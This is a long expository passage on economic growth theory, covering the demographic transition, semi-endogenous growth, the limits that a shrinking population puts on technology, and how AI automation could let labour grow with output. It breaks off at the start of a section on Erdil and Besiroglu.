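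The number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between the start of the simulation and the twentieth century. Jones expresses this increase as the product of three factors: 108 from a larger population, 4 from the help that earlier ideas give to later ones, and 245 from the increase in the share paid to inventors. Before 1900, population and the inventors' share each contribute a factor of roughly 38. The inventors' share then jumps from 0.4% in the nineteenth century to 5% in the twentieth.

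If it had stayed at 0.4%, an industrial revolution would still have happened in the simulation, but more than 300 years later. Jones concludes that something like an industrial revolution was inevitable, but that the one that occurred depended on better institutions.

The conclusion about institutions is less certain than the numbers make it look, because Jones assumes the figure of 5% and chooses the earlier shares to match the actual population. Those shares therefore include the effects of everything that made people more inventive, so printing, scientific methods and mass schooling would all be counted as better property rights. The counterfactual does show that population growth alone, with nineteenth-century research effort, would have produced modern incomes much later.

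The simulation also gets the fall in births wrong. Population growth peaks in 2025, about sixty years too late, and the population levels off at more than 25 billion. Part of the error arises because simulated income is too low, at only about $3,100 per person in 2000, compared with an estimate of $5,145 for 1992. But his fitted curve is still close to its peak even at $4,533. Actual births fell at lower incomes than the curve implies, which suggests that something besides the value of parents' time contributed to the fall.

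*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) leaves out both the effect of population on ideas and parents' choice of how many children to have. In its model, people can produce the same good on farms, which need land, labour and capital, or in factories, which need only labour and capital. Productivity improves steadily in both, for reasons the model doesn't explain. At first, factories are too unproductive to run at a profit, and population growth absorbs the productivity gains on farms, keeping wages constant.

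Factory productivity keeps rising while wages and the cost of capital don't, so opening a factory must eventually become profitable. Workers then move off the land, and an extra person reduces everyone else's income by less. That is, ℓ falls towards zero, so population growth can continue without holding down wages. The value of American farmland fell from 88% of a year's output in 1870 to 9% in 1990, which fits this account.

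English records also show the change. Real wages had no trend between 1264 and 1800. Between 1410 and 1510, when plague had left the population about a third below its trend, they were more than 50% above normal. Output per hour rose 22-fold between 1780 and 1989, while Britain's population grew about fivefold. A model in which land stops mattering can explain this change, but it can't explain why births fell. Hansen and Prescott, who use such a model, choose the relation between living standards and population growth to match history.

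### Evidence on why births fell

Income alone poorly explains when birth rates began to fall in Europe. Galor and Weil report that birth rates peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875, although Germany was much poorer. If births fell once parents passed a certain income, Germany's decline should have started decades later.

Falling child mortality is hard to reconcile with the timing of the fall in births. Parents who want two surviving children need fewer births when more children survive. But life expectancy in England rose from 33 to 40 between the 1740s and the 1840s, and births went on rising for another generation. Also, if parents have fewer births only because they have fewer dead children to replace, the number of surviving children stays the same. Lower mortality could reduce that number if parents had been having extra children in case some died, because they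 would need fewer extra births when deaths were rare.

France is the hardest case for all the economic explanations. French couples began to limit their families in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before the English, who were richer, more urban and more industrialized. Life expectancy in France rose from 25 to 40 over the same century, so lower mortality may have contributed. Guillaume Blanc's *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* attributes the early decline mainly to the weakening influence of the Catholic Church. If so, a change in norms can reduce births well before schooling or factories become common.

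Schooling fits the later decline better. English people born in 1801–05 averaged 2.3 years of school, those born in 1852–56 averaged 5.2, and those born around 1900 averaged 9.1. Births per thousand women of childbearing age fell from 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Schooling had more than doubled before births began to fall. Galor and Weil's model allows for this delay, because rising income can offset the effect of schooling for a while. This allowance makes the theory harder to refute with national averages.

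Comparisons between places are more informative. Becker, Cinnirella and Woessmann (2010), in *The trade-off between fertility and education*, studied 334 Prussian counties in 1849, before the general decline in birth rates. Counties with more schooling had fewer children per woman. To test for causation, they used the differences in schooling predicted by land distribution and distance to Wittenberg, where Luther had preached that everyone should read the Bible. They found that schooling and births each affected the other. Counties with more schooling in 1849 also had larger falls in births between 1880 and 1905. Distance from Wittenberg is an imperfect test because Protestantism could have influenced family size in ways besides schooling.

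Studies of twins give the theory less support. Parents of twins often have one more child than they planned, so if larger families reduce schooling, the twins' siblings should get less of it. Rosenzweig and Wolpin (1980) found this in rural India. But Black, Devereux and Salvanes (2005), in *The More the Merrier?*, found almost no effect in data on the whole population of Norway, and Angrist, Lavy and Schlosser (2010) found none in Israel.

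In Norway and Israel the state pays for most schooling, so an extra child takes little away from the others. That may not have been true for a Prussian farmer's children. The twin studies also test whether an unplanned child reduces schooling, whereas Galor and Weil claim that parents have fewer children when schooling becomes more valuable. The results still cast some doubt on their claim, because both effects depend on schooling being expensive for parents.

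The evidence on women's time is mostly indirect. Studies that Galor and Weil cite found that women's participation in the labour force falls as poor countries get richer and rises again in rich ones. The rise is what one would expect if better jobs meant that women gave up more income to raise children. It could equally mean that women with fewer children have more time for paid work.

A programme in Matlab, Bangladesh, provides something close to an experiment on contraception. From 1977, health workers took contraceptives and maternal health care door to door in about half of 141 villages. Joshi and Schultz found in 2007 that by 1982 women in these villages were having about 15% fewer children than women in the others, and that the difference lasted until 1996. This is a large effect for one programme, but fertility worldwide has fallen by more than half since the 1950s. The French and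 English declines also began before modern contraceptives existed. Contraception seems to help couples have the number of children they want, while other causes determine most of the change in that number.

### Which causes could reverse

Lower child mortality will last as long as medicine, sanitation and food supplies do. Knowledge of contraception is also hard to lose, though governments can restrict access. When Romania banned most abortions in 1966, births per woman almost doubled within a year, from 1.9 to 3.7, then fell again as people found ways round the law.

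While wages are high and parents do most of the childcare themselves, the earnings they give up to care for children should keep births low. Cheaper childcare would weaken this effect, and so would fathers doing more of the care. Neither would necessarily raise births by much, because raising educated children has other costs.

Norms can change in either direction. American women had a little over two children each in the 1930s and more than three and a half in the late 1950s, even though they had become richer and better educated. The number then fell below two in the 1970s. This baby boom is a reason not to treat the downward half of Kremer's curve as a fixed law.

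Galor and Weil's mechanism could partly reverse itself. In their model, parents choose more schooling because technology is changing quickly. If the population shrinks, there are fewer inventors, technology changes more slowly and schooling becomes less valuable, so parents choose less of it and have more children. The model gives no firm prediction of whether this would be enough to stop the population shrinking, or of whether population growth in a modern economy will be positive, zero or negative.

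In his equations, Jones has to assume a value for the birth rate that people would choose if their income were infinite. He sets both this and the corresponding death rate to zero, so that population growth eventually stops. He concedes that one could argue for a positive birth rate. If it were even slightly above the death rate, the population would keep growing however rich people became.

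## How growth became steady once population stopped following income

In a Malthusian economy, extra output leads to a larger population. This link disappears after the demographic transition because richer parents no longer have more children. Firms can still use output to build machines and laboratories, but extra output no longer adds workers. The same equations can then produce slowing or steady growth instead of acceleration.

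### Labour as a fixed input

Growth tends to accelerate when the returns to research, r, exceed the fixed share, ℓ. In Roodman's main example, ℓ rises from 0.1 to 0.7 once population and human capital stop growing with output.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates 1−φ at 3.1 for the whole American economy, assuming that λ is 1. This makes r about 0.32. The paper measures research by the number of skilled people that research spending could hire. In Roodman's model, output pays for research directly, so he adjusts the same spending for consumer prices instead of wages. This gives 4.0 for 1−φ and 0.25 for r.

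Both values are above 0.1 and well below 0.7. The table shows what this means for a 10% improvement in technology, using Roodman's figure.

| | ℓ = 0.1 | ℓ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Output, once the other inputs have caught up | 159% higher | 15% higher |
| Percentage progress per unit of research | 32% lower | 32% lower |
| Growth rate of technology | 77% higher | 22% lower |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both columns. Growth speeds up when population and capital can both grow, because output then rises enough to support far more research. When only capital can grow, the extra research is too little to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

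This arithmetic is only illustrative because it applies a modern estimate of r to a past economy. With Kremer's land share of one-third, 0.32 narrowly fails even the old test. Estimates of r also vary a lot. An earlier version of the same study (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gives 3.4 for 1−φ. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) divides technology growth of 1.61% a year by research growth of 4.2%.

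| Source of the estimate | r | Above 0.1? | Above 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman, recent American data | 0.25 | yes | no |
| Bloom and colleagues, 2017 version | 0.29 | yes | no |
| Bloom and colleagues, 2020 version | 0.32 | yes | no |
| *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* | 0.38 | yes | no |
| Roodman, world output since 10,000 BCE | 1.25 | yes | yes |
| Jones, simulation from 25,000 BCE | 1.5 | yes | yes |
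| Kremer, history and modern growth combined | 2 | yes | yes |

None of the estimates of r from modern research data is above 1, while all those that draw on ancient history are. Growth in the richest countries has not kept accelerating since their birth rates fell, as it should have if r were still above 1.

### Growth at the pace of the number of researchers

When r is below ℓ, growth fades away unless some input keeps growing independently. In Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, that input is population. Earlier models, including an influential one by Paul Romer, had assumed that φ is 1, so that doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate of technology. Jones objected that industrialised countries had greatly expanded their research without growing any faster.

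He starts from the same research equation as before, with S for the number of researchers:

growth rate of A = g · S^λ / A^(1−φ)

Suppose the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n. The top of the fraction then grows at λn, and the bottom grows at 1−φ times the growth rate of technology. The fraction stays constant only if top and bottom grow equally fast, which requires

growth rate of A = λn / (1−φ) = r · n

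With r = 0.32 and 1% more researchers every year, technology eventually grows at 0.32% a year. If technology grows faster than this, the problems get harder more quickly than the number of researchers rises, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, growth picks up. With a constant number of researchers, its growth rate falls towards zero.

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model usually takes as given. If a government permanently doubles the share of workers in research, technology grows faster for a while, then its growth rate returns to r · n. Technology ends up about 25% more advanced than it would have been. In Romer's model, the same policy would double the growth rate permanently.

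How quickly growth slows to its long-run rate depends heavily on 1−φ. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calculates that growth of 2% a year would take 14 years to fall halfway to a long-run rate of 1% if 1−φ is 3, 41 years if it is 1, and 203 years if it is 0.2.

The result changes a little if output pays for research directly. Technology must then grow r times as fast as output. If land is negligible, output grows at n plus 1/ℓ times the growth rate of technology. Solving the two conditions together gives

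growth rate of output = n · ℓ / (ℓ − r)

With r = 0.25, ℓ = 0.7 and 1% population growth, output grows by about 1.6% a year and income per person by about 0.6%. As r gets closer to ℓ, the steady rate rises without limit, and once r is above ℓ there is no positive steady rate. Roodman derives a more general version of this result. The rise in ℓ above r that stopped growth from accelerating therefore also made steady growth possible.

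### Why Kremer's φ is so much higher

Kremer's values of φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2, which give r = 2, depend on his assumption that technology grows 2% a year and population 1% in the modern steady state. In his model, which has land but no capital, income per person grows at (r − ℓ)·n in the long run, because population growth improves technology but leaves less land per person. With his numbers this is 1.67% a year, very close to the American average since 1820. The match isn't independent evidence, since he chose the 2% and the 1% to describe modern economies.

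Kremer's φ of 0.4 and the −2 or −3 from modern research data differ mainly because of what counts as research input. Kremer uses the number of people, which grows at 1% a year, while Bloom and colleagues use research effort, which rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year. Dividing 2% by 1% gives an r of 2, while dividing technology growth of about 1.5% by 4.3% gives about 0.35. Over the same period, percentage progress per unit of research fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Nearly all of this fall comes from the extra research, with slower productivity growth contributing less than a factor of two.

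Kremer's shortcut would be valid if a constant share of people did research. That share has risen greatly, so he attributes to population some progress that came from a larger share of people doing research. This is a good reason to prefer the lower values of r for the modern period.

The lower values also have problems. Bloom and colleagues count investment in software, music, books and films as well as research and development (R&D). Jones suspects that official figures miss a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm. If this uncounted research was a larger share of the total in the 1930s than it is now, total research effort has grown more slowly than the official figures, and r is higher. The choice of λ matters less, because the estimate of 1−φ falls along with it. When Bloom and colleagues lower λ from 1 to 0.75, research productivity halves every 17 years instead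 of every 13, but r hardly changes.

One set of values does not easily fit both periods. If r has always been 0.32 and land's share of output was a third, population growth could never have accelerated. If land's share was only a tenth, population growth proportional to population would have required a λ of about 1.45, meaning that researchers make each other much more productive, and a φ of about −3.5. A simpler possibility is that φ has fallen, perhaps because inventors found the easier ideas first. Kremer considered a much larger fall in φ implausible because science has become more systematic, and his objection also applies here to some extent.

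### Steady American growth and falling population growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth has fallen by three-quarters. If income growth depended on the American population alone, it should have fallen by about as much.

American economic growth could stay steady while American population growth slowed, partly because Americans use ideas from everywhere. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023), the relevant number is how many people are searching for ideas worldwide. That number could keep growing quickly because world population growth was still rising until the 1960s and more countries were starting to do research.

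In Kremer's model, the growth rate of technology depends on a weighted sum of past population growth, so it can keep rising for some time after population growth starts to fall.

Jones adds that other changes raised growth temporarily. He divides the average growth in American income per person since the 1950s, about 2% a year, as follows.

| Source | Percentage points a year | Limit |
|---|---|---|
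| More schooling | 0.5 | People have finite lives |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 | At best there is no waste |
| More of the workforce in research | 0.7 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| A larger workforce | 0.3 | None while population grows |

Schooling rose by slightly under a year per decade over the twentieth century, and each extra year of schooling raises a worker's output by 5–7%. Employment rose from about 55% to 62% of the population, largely because more women took paid jobs. The figure for talent comes from research on falling discrimination against women and Black Americans. That figure is uncertain because another study found that American manufacturing had become worse at directing resources to their most productive uses, though much of this apparent decline may be measurement error.

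This leaves 1 percentage point for new ideas. Jones assumes that r is one-third and that the workforce grows by 1% a year, so population growth contributes 0.33 points. He attributes the remaining 0.67 points to a rising share of workers in research, which would have to grow by 2% a year. The split therefore depends largely on the assumed value of r. With r = 0.5, each would contribute half a point. With Kremer's r of 2, population growth would have contributed 2 points, twice the total for ideas, so the research share would have had to fall.

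If the temporary sources ran out and the workforce kept growing by 1% a year, income per person would grow by about 0.33% a year and double every 210 years instead of every 35. Schooling is already near its limit. The shares of young Americans who finish high school and college have been roughly level since the 1990s, at about 85% for high school and one-third for college.

The share of workers doing research can't rise for ever, but it could rise for much longer. If it were 1% today and grew by 2% a year, it would take almost two centuries to reach half the workforce.

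Temporary changes can also produce a growth rate that looks permanent. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, shows that growth can stay constant, above its long-run rate, as long as schooling and the research share keep rising. This shows how the American record was possible but doesn't explain why growth was so steady, since the temporary sources had to strengthen about as fast as American population growth slowed. The accounting also begins in the 1950s, so it leaves out the first 130 years of steady growth.

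### Theories in which product variety absorbs the extra researchers

In the late 1990s, several economists proposed another way to explain why more research had not brought faster growth. One of them was Alwyn Young, in *Growth Without Scale Effects*. They suggested that a larger population develops more kinds of products, and researchers spread out over them. If N is the number of products,

growth rate of each product's quality = g · S / N

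Suppose 100 researchers work on 10 products and improve each by 2% a year. If the population doubles, 200 researchers work on 20 products, so each product still has 10 researchers and still improves by 2% a year. Growth depends on the share of people who do research, and falling population growth needn't slow it. A permanent rise in that share would raise growth permanently.

Population size still matters for the level of income in most of these models. Jones (1998) notes in *Growth* that a larger population generally raises either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income in idea-based models.

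The theories fit the fall in American population growth well, but they require that researchers working on one product can keep improving it by the same percentage every year. Bloom and colleagues tested this by measuring research on particular products. The last column shows how much more research it takes to sustain the same percentage growth after a product's performance has doubled. Where the column gives two figures, they used two measures of research.

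| | Fall in research productivity, per year | 1−φ | Research needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Corn | 6.2% or 9.9% | 4.5 or 7.2 | 23 or 147 times |
| Soybeans | 4.4% or 7.3% | 3.8 or 6.3 | 14 or 79 times |
| Wheat | 3.3% or 6.1% | 3.7 or 6.8 | 13 or 111 times |
| Cotton | 3.4%, or a rise of 1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 | 6 times, or about half |

Chip density grew by about 35% a year for four decades, but by the end it took 18 times as many researchers to sustain that rate. Research productivity fell quickly in chips because density doubled so often, even though each doubling made the next only slightly harder. Apart from one measure for cotton, the farm crops show much stronger diminishing returns. Among 1,712 American firms that Bloom and colleagues followed for two decades, research productivity rose in 22% and was roughly constant in only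 3%.

These results are strong evidence against constant research productivity within products. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that creating new products could still be as productive as ever if all the additional researchers had gone into improving old ones. They find this unlikely, since it is unclear why the number of people working on new products would stay constant as the population grew.

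Supporters of the variety theories also cite American data. Growth in the number of R&D workers slowed without a matching slowdown in TFP growth, and the share of output spent on R&D had no trend. This fits a theory in which the research share sets the growth rate. It is harder to reconcile with semi-endogenous growth, unless foreign research or slow adjustment made up the difference.

Ideas may also not be getting harder to find. A study of American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), found that the returns to R&D had risen sharply. It attributes weak overall growth to new technology now making existing technology obsolete faster. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention that firms may be doing more research just to defend their market position. In either case r would still be low for the economy as a whole,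 but because of competition between firms, which could change, rather than a shortage of easy ideas.

### Does steady growth need a coincidence?

Roodman objects to all theories of exactly steady growth. If every input depends on output, a constant positive growth rate is possible only when r exactly equals ℓ. Economists call such a requirement a knife-edge assumption, because the smallest departure from it changes the outcome. He notes that the requirement is an instance of a more general 2007 result by the economist Jakub Growiec.

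Standard models avoid the problem by assuming that some outside factor grows at a constant rate. In Robert Solow's model from the 1950s it is technology, and in Jones's it is population. In the variety theories, growth is steady only if the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers. If products multiplied more slowly, the number of researchers per product would keep rising and growth would accelerate.

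Growth can still look steady for a long time if φ is close to 1 but not exactly 1. American income per person has doubled about five times since 1820. With a constant number of researchers and a φ of 0.9, five doublings of technology would cut its growth rate by 29%. With a φ of 1.1, they would raise it by 41%. Two centuries of fairly steady growth would therefore only require φ to be close to 1. But modern estimates are around −2 or −3, so this can't be how American growth became steady unless those estimates are badly wrong.

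Jones defends his assumption by arguing that population is different from other inputs. Living things reproduce in proportion to their number, as when one cell divides into two and two into four, but nothing similar makes machines or ideas grow in proportion to themselves. This explains why population grows exponentially when birth and death rates are constant, but not why those rates should be constant, and in the United States population growth fell by three-quarters.

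Better-educated researchers could in principle substitute for more researchers. In a 1988 model by Robert Lucas, people's skills can grow exponentially forever, but only if a child whose parents have twice the skills learns twice as much in each hour of school. Jones sees essentially no evidence for this. The model also implies that countries with more schooling grow permanently faster, and that growth should have sped up as schooling expanded during the twentieth century, neither of which happened.

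Roodman concludes that two centuries of steady growth could be a temporary departure from acceleration or the start of a slowdown. The knife-edge argument is a good reason not to assume that growth will stay at 1.7% a year, but it doesn't show how soon growth will change or in which direction.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The American record alone can't show which kind of theory is right, because the population, the number of products and the research share all rose together. A better test would be a period in which the number of researchers worldwide stopped growing but their share of the population stayed the same. Growth would then continue as before in the variety theories but slow down in the semi-endogenous ones, getting halfway to its new rate within a couple of decades if 1−φ is about 3. Bloom and colleagues raise the possibility that slower growth in research has already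 contributed to the worldwide productivity slowdown of the early twenty-first century.

A lasting rise in the worldwide research share would also test the semi-endogenous model against the variety theories. Both predict faster growth at first, but the increase in growth fades in the semi-endogenous model and lasts in the variety theories. A rise in one country would be a poor test, because much of its technology comes from abroad.

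Economists could get an answer sooner by counting how many researchers create new kinds of products and how many improve existing ones. If the number working on new products has grown many times over without new products appearing any faster, the variety theories lose their remaining defense. The knife-edge argument is much harder to test, since a slow drift in the growth rate could take centuries to distinguish from the effects of wars, recessions and changes in how statisticians measure output.

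## What a shrinking population implies for growth

In the semi-endogenous model, technology eventually grows at r times the growth rate of the number of researchers. This formula does not apply when the number of researchers shrinks, because it would give a negative rate even though the remaining researchers still add to technology every year. *The End of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that technology in this case keeps improving but approaches a ceiling that it never passes.

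### Deriving the ceiling

Jones uses the same research equation as before, with β for 1−φ, so a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Suppose λ is 1 and the number of researchers falls from S₀ at a constant rate η. Then

growth rate of A = k · S₀ · e^(−ηt) / A^β

where k is the research productivity of one person. Multiplying both sides by A^β leaves only the shrinking workforce on the right. The left side is then 1/β times the rate of change of A^β, so adding up the changes from today until year t gives

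A^β = A₀^β + β · k · S₀ · (1 − e^(−ηt)) / η

Today's growth rate, g₀, equals k · S₀ / A₀^β. Dividing everything by A₀^β therefore gives

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + (βg₀/η) · (1 − e^(−ηt))

As the years pass, e^(−ηt) shrinks to zero, and technology approaches

A* = A₀ · (1 + βg₀/η)^(1/β)

Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is 3.1 for the American economy. If technology is now growing at 1% a year and the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year, then βg₀/η is 6.2, and the ceiling on technology is 7.2^(1/3.1), or 1.89 times today's level.

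| Years from the start | Researchers remaining | Technology (start = 1) | Growth of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 78% | 1.32 | 0.33% |
| 100 | 61% | 1.49 | 0.18% |
| 200 | 37% | 1.67 | 0.07% |
| 500 | 8% | 1.85 | 0.01% |

Technology reaches a ceiling because the total amount of future research is finite. If the workforce shrinks by 0.5% a year forever, all future researchers together will do only as much research as today's workforce could do in 200 years. A constant workforce would bring technology to the same 1.89 times today's level after 200 years, but would then keep improving it, doubling today's level after about 244 years and doubling it again after roughly another 2,100. Jones therefore distinguishes a small population from a shrinking one, since only the former can keep improving technology without limit.

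The fall in population makes little difference in the first century. With a constant number of researchers, technology would reach 1.58 after 100 years, compared with 1.49 in the table. Most of the early slowdown would happen even if the population didn't fall, because ideas get harder to find.

In Jones's model, income per person rises in proportion to technology, while total output also depends on the number of people. If the population shrinks at the same rate as the number of researchers, total output in this example starts to fall after 26 years, when technology is growing by less than 0.5% a year. Income per person keeps rising towards its ceiling.

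### How the ceiling changes with β and η

The next table gives the ceiling as a multiple of today's technology, again starting from 1% growth.

| β | Decline of 0.1% a year | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22,000 | 55 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The top row shows Romer's model, in which a constant number of researchers would produce exponential growth forever. Even in this model, a shrinking workforce leads to a ceiling of e^(g₀/η) times today's level, but if the decline is slow, the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters. When β is 3.1, by contrast, halving the rate of decline from 0.5% to 0.25% raises the ceiling by only about a fifth.

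Jones uses either β = 3 with λ = 1, or β = 2 with λ = 0.75. If the population falls by 1% a year, these values give incomes 60–90% above today's. He says technology takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling, but his formula gives those times for a decline of 0.5% a year. For a decline of 1%, it gives about 50 to 75 years.

He also leaves out forgetting. If people lost knowledge at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall rather than level off.

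### How fast the population might shrink

World population is still growing, so the decline in these examples has not begun. In its central projection, the United Nations expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s and fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100, 700 million fewer people than it expected for that year a decade earlier. It also puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30%, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*. Budget cuts have delayed the next edition of these projections until 2027, as [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism* reports.

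Other projections are lower. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) think global fertility has probably already fallen below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman, whereas the United Nations expects this in 2036. They put the population peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to Chip.pl's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać* (2026), and support their case by comparing the UN's figures with registered births in 37 countries. The UN's own low-birth-rate scenario, which the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cites in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), has a similar peak.

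| Projection | Peak | Year of peak | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, central | 10.3 billion | mid-2080s | 10.2 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 9 billion | about 2056 | not given |
| United Nations, low births | 8.9 billion | 2053 | 7.0 billion |

In the low scenario, the population shrinks by an average of 0.5% a year between its peak and 2100, the same rate as in the worked example. In the central projection it shrinks by less than 0.1% a year over the rest of the century.

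After that, the rate depends on how many children people have. With 30 years between generations, 1.8 children per woman means a long-run population decline of about 0.5% a year, and 1.3 means about 1.6%. With β = 3.1, a fall from 1.8 to 1.3 would lower the ceiling from 1.89 to 1.42. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick show how easily the average could fall that far. In their example, 100 women average 1.8 children; 15 have none and five have four. If 11 more have none, 13 more have only one and nobody has four, the average drops to 1.3, although about three-quarters of the women have the same number of children as before.

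### More researchers from fewer people

The η in the formula is the rate at which the number of researchers falls, which can differ from the rate at which the population falls. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, from For Our Posterity, quotes Jones asking how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. If better opportunities doubled the number of researchers once, and that number then fell by 0.5% a year, the ceiling in the worked example would rise from 1.89 to 2.31.

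A steadily rising research share would do more. If 1% of people do research today and this share grows by 0.5% a year, the number of researchers would stay constant while the population shrank by 0.5% a year. The share would take almost 800 years to reach one-half, so the ceiling could be irrelevant for a very long time. Growth would still be slow, since even a constant number of researchers takes 244 years to double technology.

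New researchers would increasingly have to come from outside today's richest countries and China. In *Global Labor Mobility between Shrinking and Growing Labor Forces*, Pritchett (2026) expects the working-age population to shrink in those countries and to grow by less than 30% by 2050 in every developing region except Africa. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) projects that China will lose 155.8 million people over the next 25 years and that Africa's share of world population will rise from 19% to 26%. How long the number of researchers keeps growing may therefore depend a lot on schools and universities in Africa and South Asia. Migration could help if people do more research in the countries they move to.

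Longer education can also make each researcher more productive for a time. But it can't make up for a falling number of researchers forever unless each generation learns more per year of school than the last. Jones doubts that this happens, for the same reason he rejects Lucas's model.

### Whether growth needs more people

Some economists reject the link between growth and population size. But in the product-variety theories, an economy with a shrinking population could keep growing at the same rate only if the number of products fell as fast as the number of researchers. If people kept making all the old products, the amount of research on each would keep falling.

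A shrinking population might also raise income per person by leaving more machines and land for each person. Jones replies that capital per person can rise forever only if the population shrinks faster than machines wear out. Populations shrink by perhaps 1% a year or less, while capital typically loses 3–5% of its value a year or more. Land doesn't wear out, so land per person keeps rising as the population shrinks. But if natural resources earn 5% of income, as in Eden and Kuruc's upper estimate, a population decline of 0.5% a year adds only about 0.025% a year to income per person. This growth has no ceiling, but at that rate income per person takes nearly 2,800 years to double.

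A shortage of workers might also lead firms to invent or adopt better machines. A research summary from MIT reports that countries with more military deaths later had higher output per person, while those with more civilian deaths had lower output per person. It attributes the difference to the scarcity of young workers, which pushes firms towards labour-saving technology. This is evidence that a smaller workforce need not make a country poorer, but it is weaker evidence about a shrinking world population, because a country that loses young workers can still adopt machines invented elsewhere.

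*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a semi-endogenous model in which income per person can rise as the population declines if research raises productivity enough. This is a weaker result than permanent growth, since income per person also rises for centuries in Jones's model. Jones says that his results are not a forecast, and that AI could produce enough ideas to keep incomes growing with fewer people.

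### Two long-run outcomes

Jones also lets parents choose how many children to have. They divide their time between work and raising children, and they care about their descendants. But they ignore the benefit of their children's ideas to everyone else, so they have fewer children than if they counted it. He compares their choices with an optimal policy, which maximises the welfare of a family line and counts this benefit.

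In Charles Jones's main example, parents' own choices make the population shrink by 0.5% a year. Income per person levels off while the population shrinks towards zero, which he calls the Empty Planet. Under the optimal policy, which leads to what he calls the Expanding Cosmos, the population grows by 1.16% a year and income per person by 0.43%. With 30-year generations, that population growth would require about three children per woman. People would spend 46% of their time raising and educating children, up from 12.5%.

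If society waits too long to adopt the optimal policy, even that policy leads to the Empty Planet. One person in a population of a million contributes roughly a millionth of its technological progress, but a million people benefit. The total value of an extra person's ideas therefore depends on how fast technology is growing, whatever the size of the population. As growth approaches zero, so does this value, and there is less reason to encourage parents to have more children than they would otherwise choose.

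In Jones's example, the turning point comes when technology grows by only about 0.1% a year. The optimal policy restores growth in both population and income if it is adopted before then, but if it is adopted later, growth slows further and the population eventually shrinks. By the time the optimal population growth rate turns negative, only a 31% gain in income per person remains.

With Jones's numbers, an economy that starts with technology growing at 1% a year would take about 240 years to reach the turning point, and its population would have fallen by about 70% by then. People could still have more children after that, and technology would grow faster again if they did, but by his standard the gain would no longer be worth the time spent raising them.

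The result also depends on how people value consumption. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster as people get richer, the Empty Planet is the only long-run outcome in his example, even without a delay. The growing outcome reappears if ideas are much more important, with r at 1 instead of 0.375.

### Whether fertility will recover

Jones mentions subsidizing children as one way to reach the growing outcome. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick doubt that fertility will recover without a large change in society. They write in their abstract, reproduced on Marginal Revolution, that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1". They expect a small rebound as women who postponed having children have them later, but think births will stay near 1 per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe.

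Selection could raise fertility without any policy. Groups that have more children make up a growing share of the population if those children stay in the group and have large families too. Jones cites ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. If such a group started as 1% of the world's population and grew by 2% a year while everyone else declined by 0.5% a year, the total population would fall by about a third, then start rising after roughly 130 years, well before the turning point in Jones's example.

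This arithmetic holds only if large families remain normal in the group for more than a century, and birth rates have fallen in many societies where they once seemed likely to stay high. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect even very religious societies to have only about 1.8 children per woman, though they accept that changes in the population's make-up could prove them wrong.

Few projections extend far enough to cover such a recovery. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) includes scenarios beyond 2100 in which births return to replacement level. The population would then eventually stop shrinking, and the ceiling would disappear. But if only half as many researchers remained by then, they would improve technology half as fast as today's number could from the same starting point.

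## How AI could turn labour into an input that output can buy

In a rich country, a firm that wants another accountant has to hire from a workforce whose size depends on how many children people had decades ago. If AI could do everything an accountant does, the firm could buy more computing power instead, and it could buy robots for physical work. The amount of labour would then grow with output, even though the population still wouldn't.

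If machines can do all the work, the fixed share, ℓ, falls from about 0.7 to the share of land and other natural resources, which Eden and Kuruc estimate at less than 5%. The returns to research, r, lie between these two values, at 0.25 to 0.32 in recent American data. Growth that would fade with human workers could therefore accelerate with machines, even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the current rate.

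AI could also let the workforce grow much faster. Human populations have rarely grown by more than about 3% a year for long, and a child takes two decades to become a worker, whereas factories can make more chips to run AI within months.

### Machines do the work and technology stands still

Technology doesn't have to improve for this to matter. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, start from an ordinary production function with technology, A, held constant:

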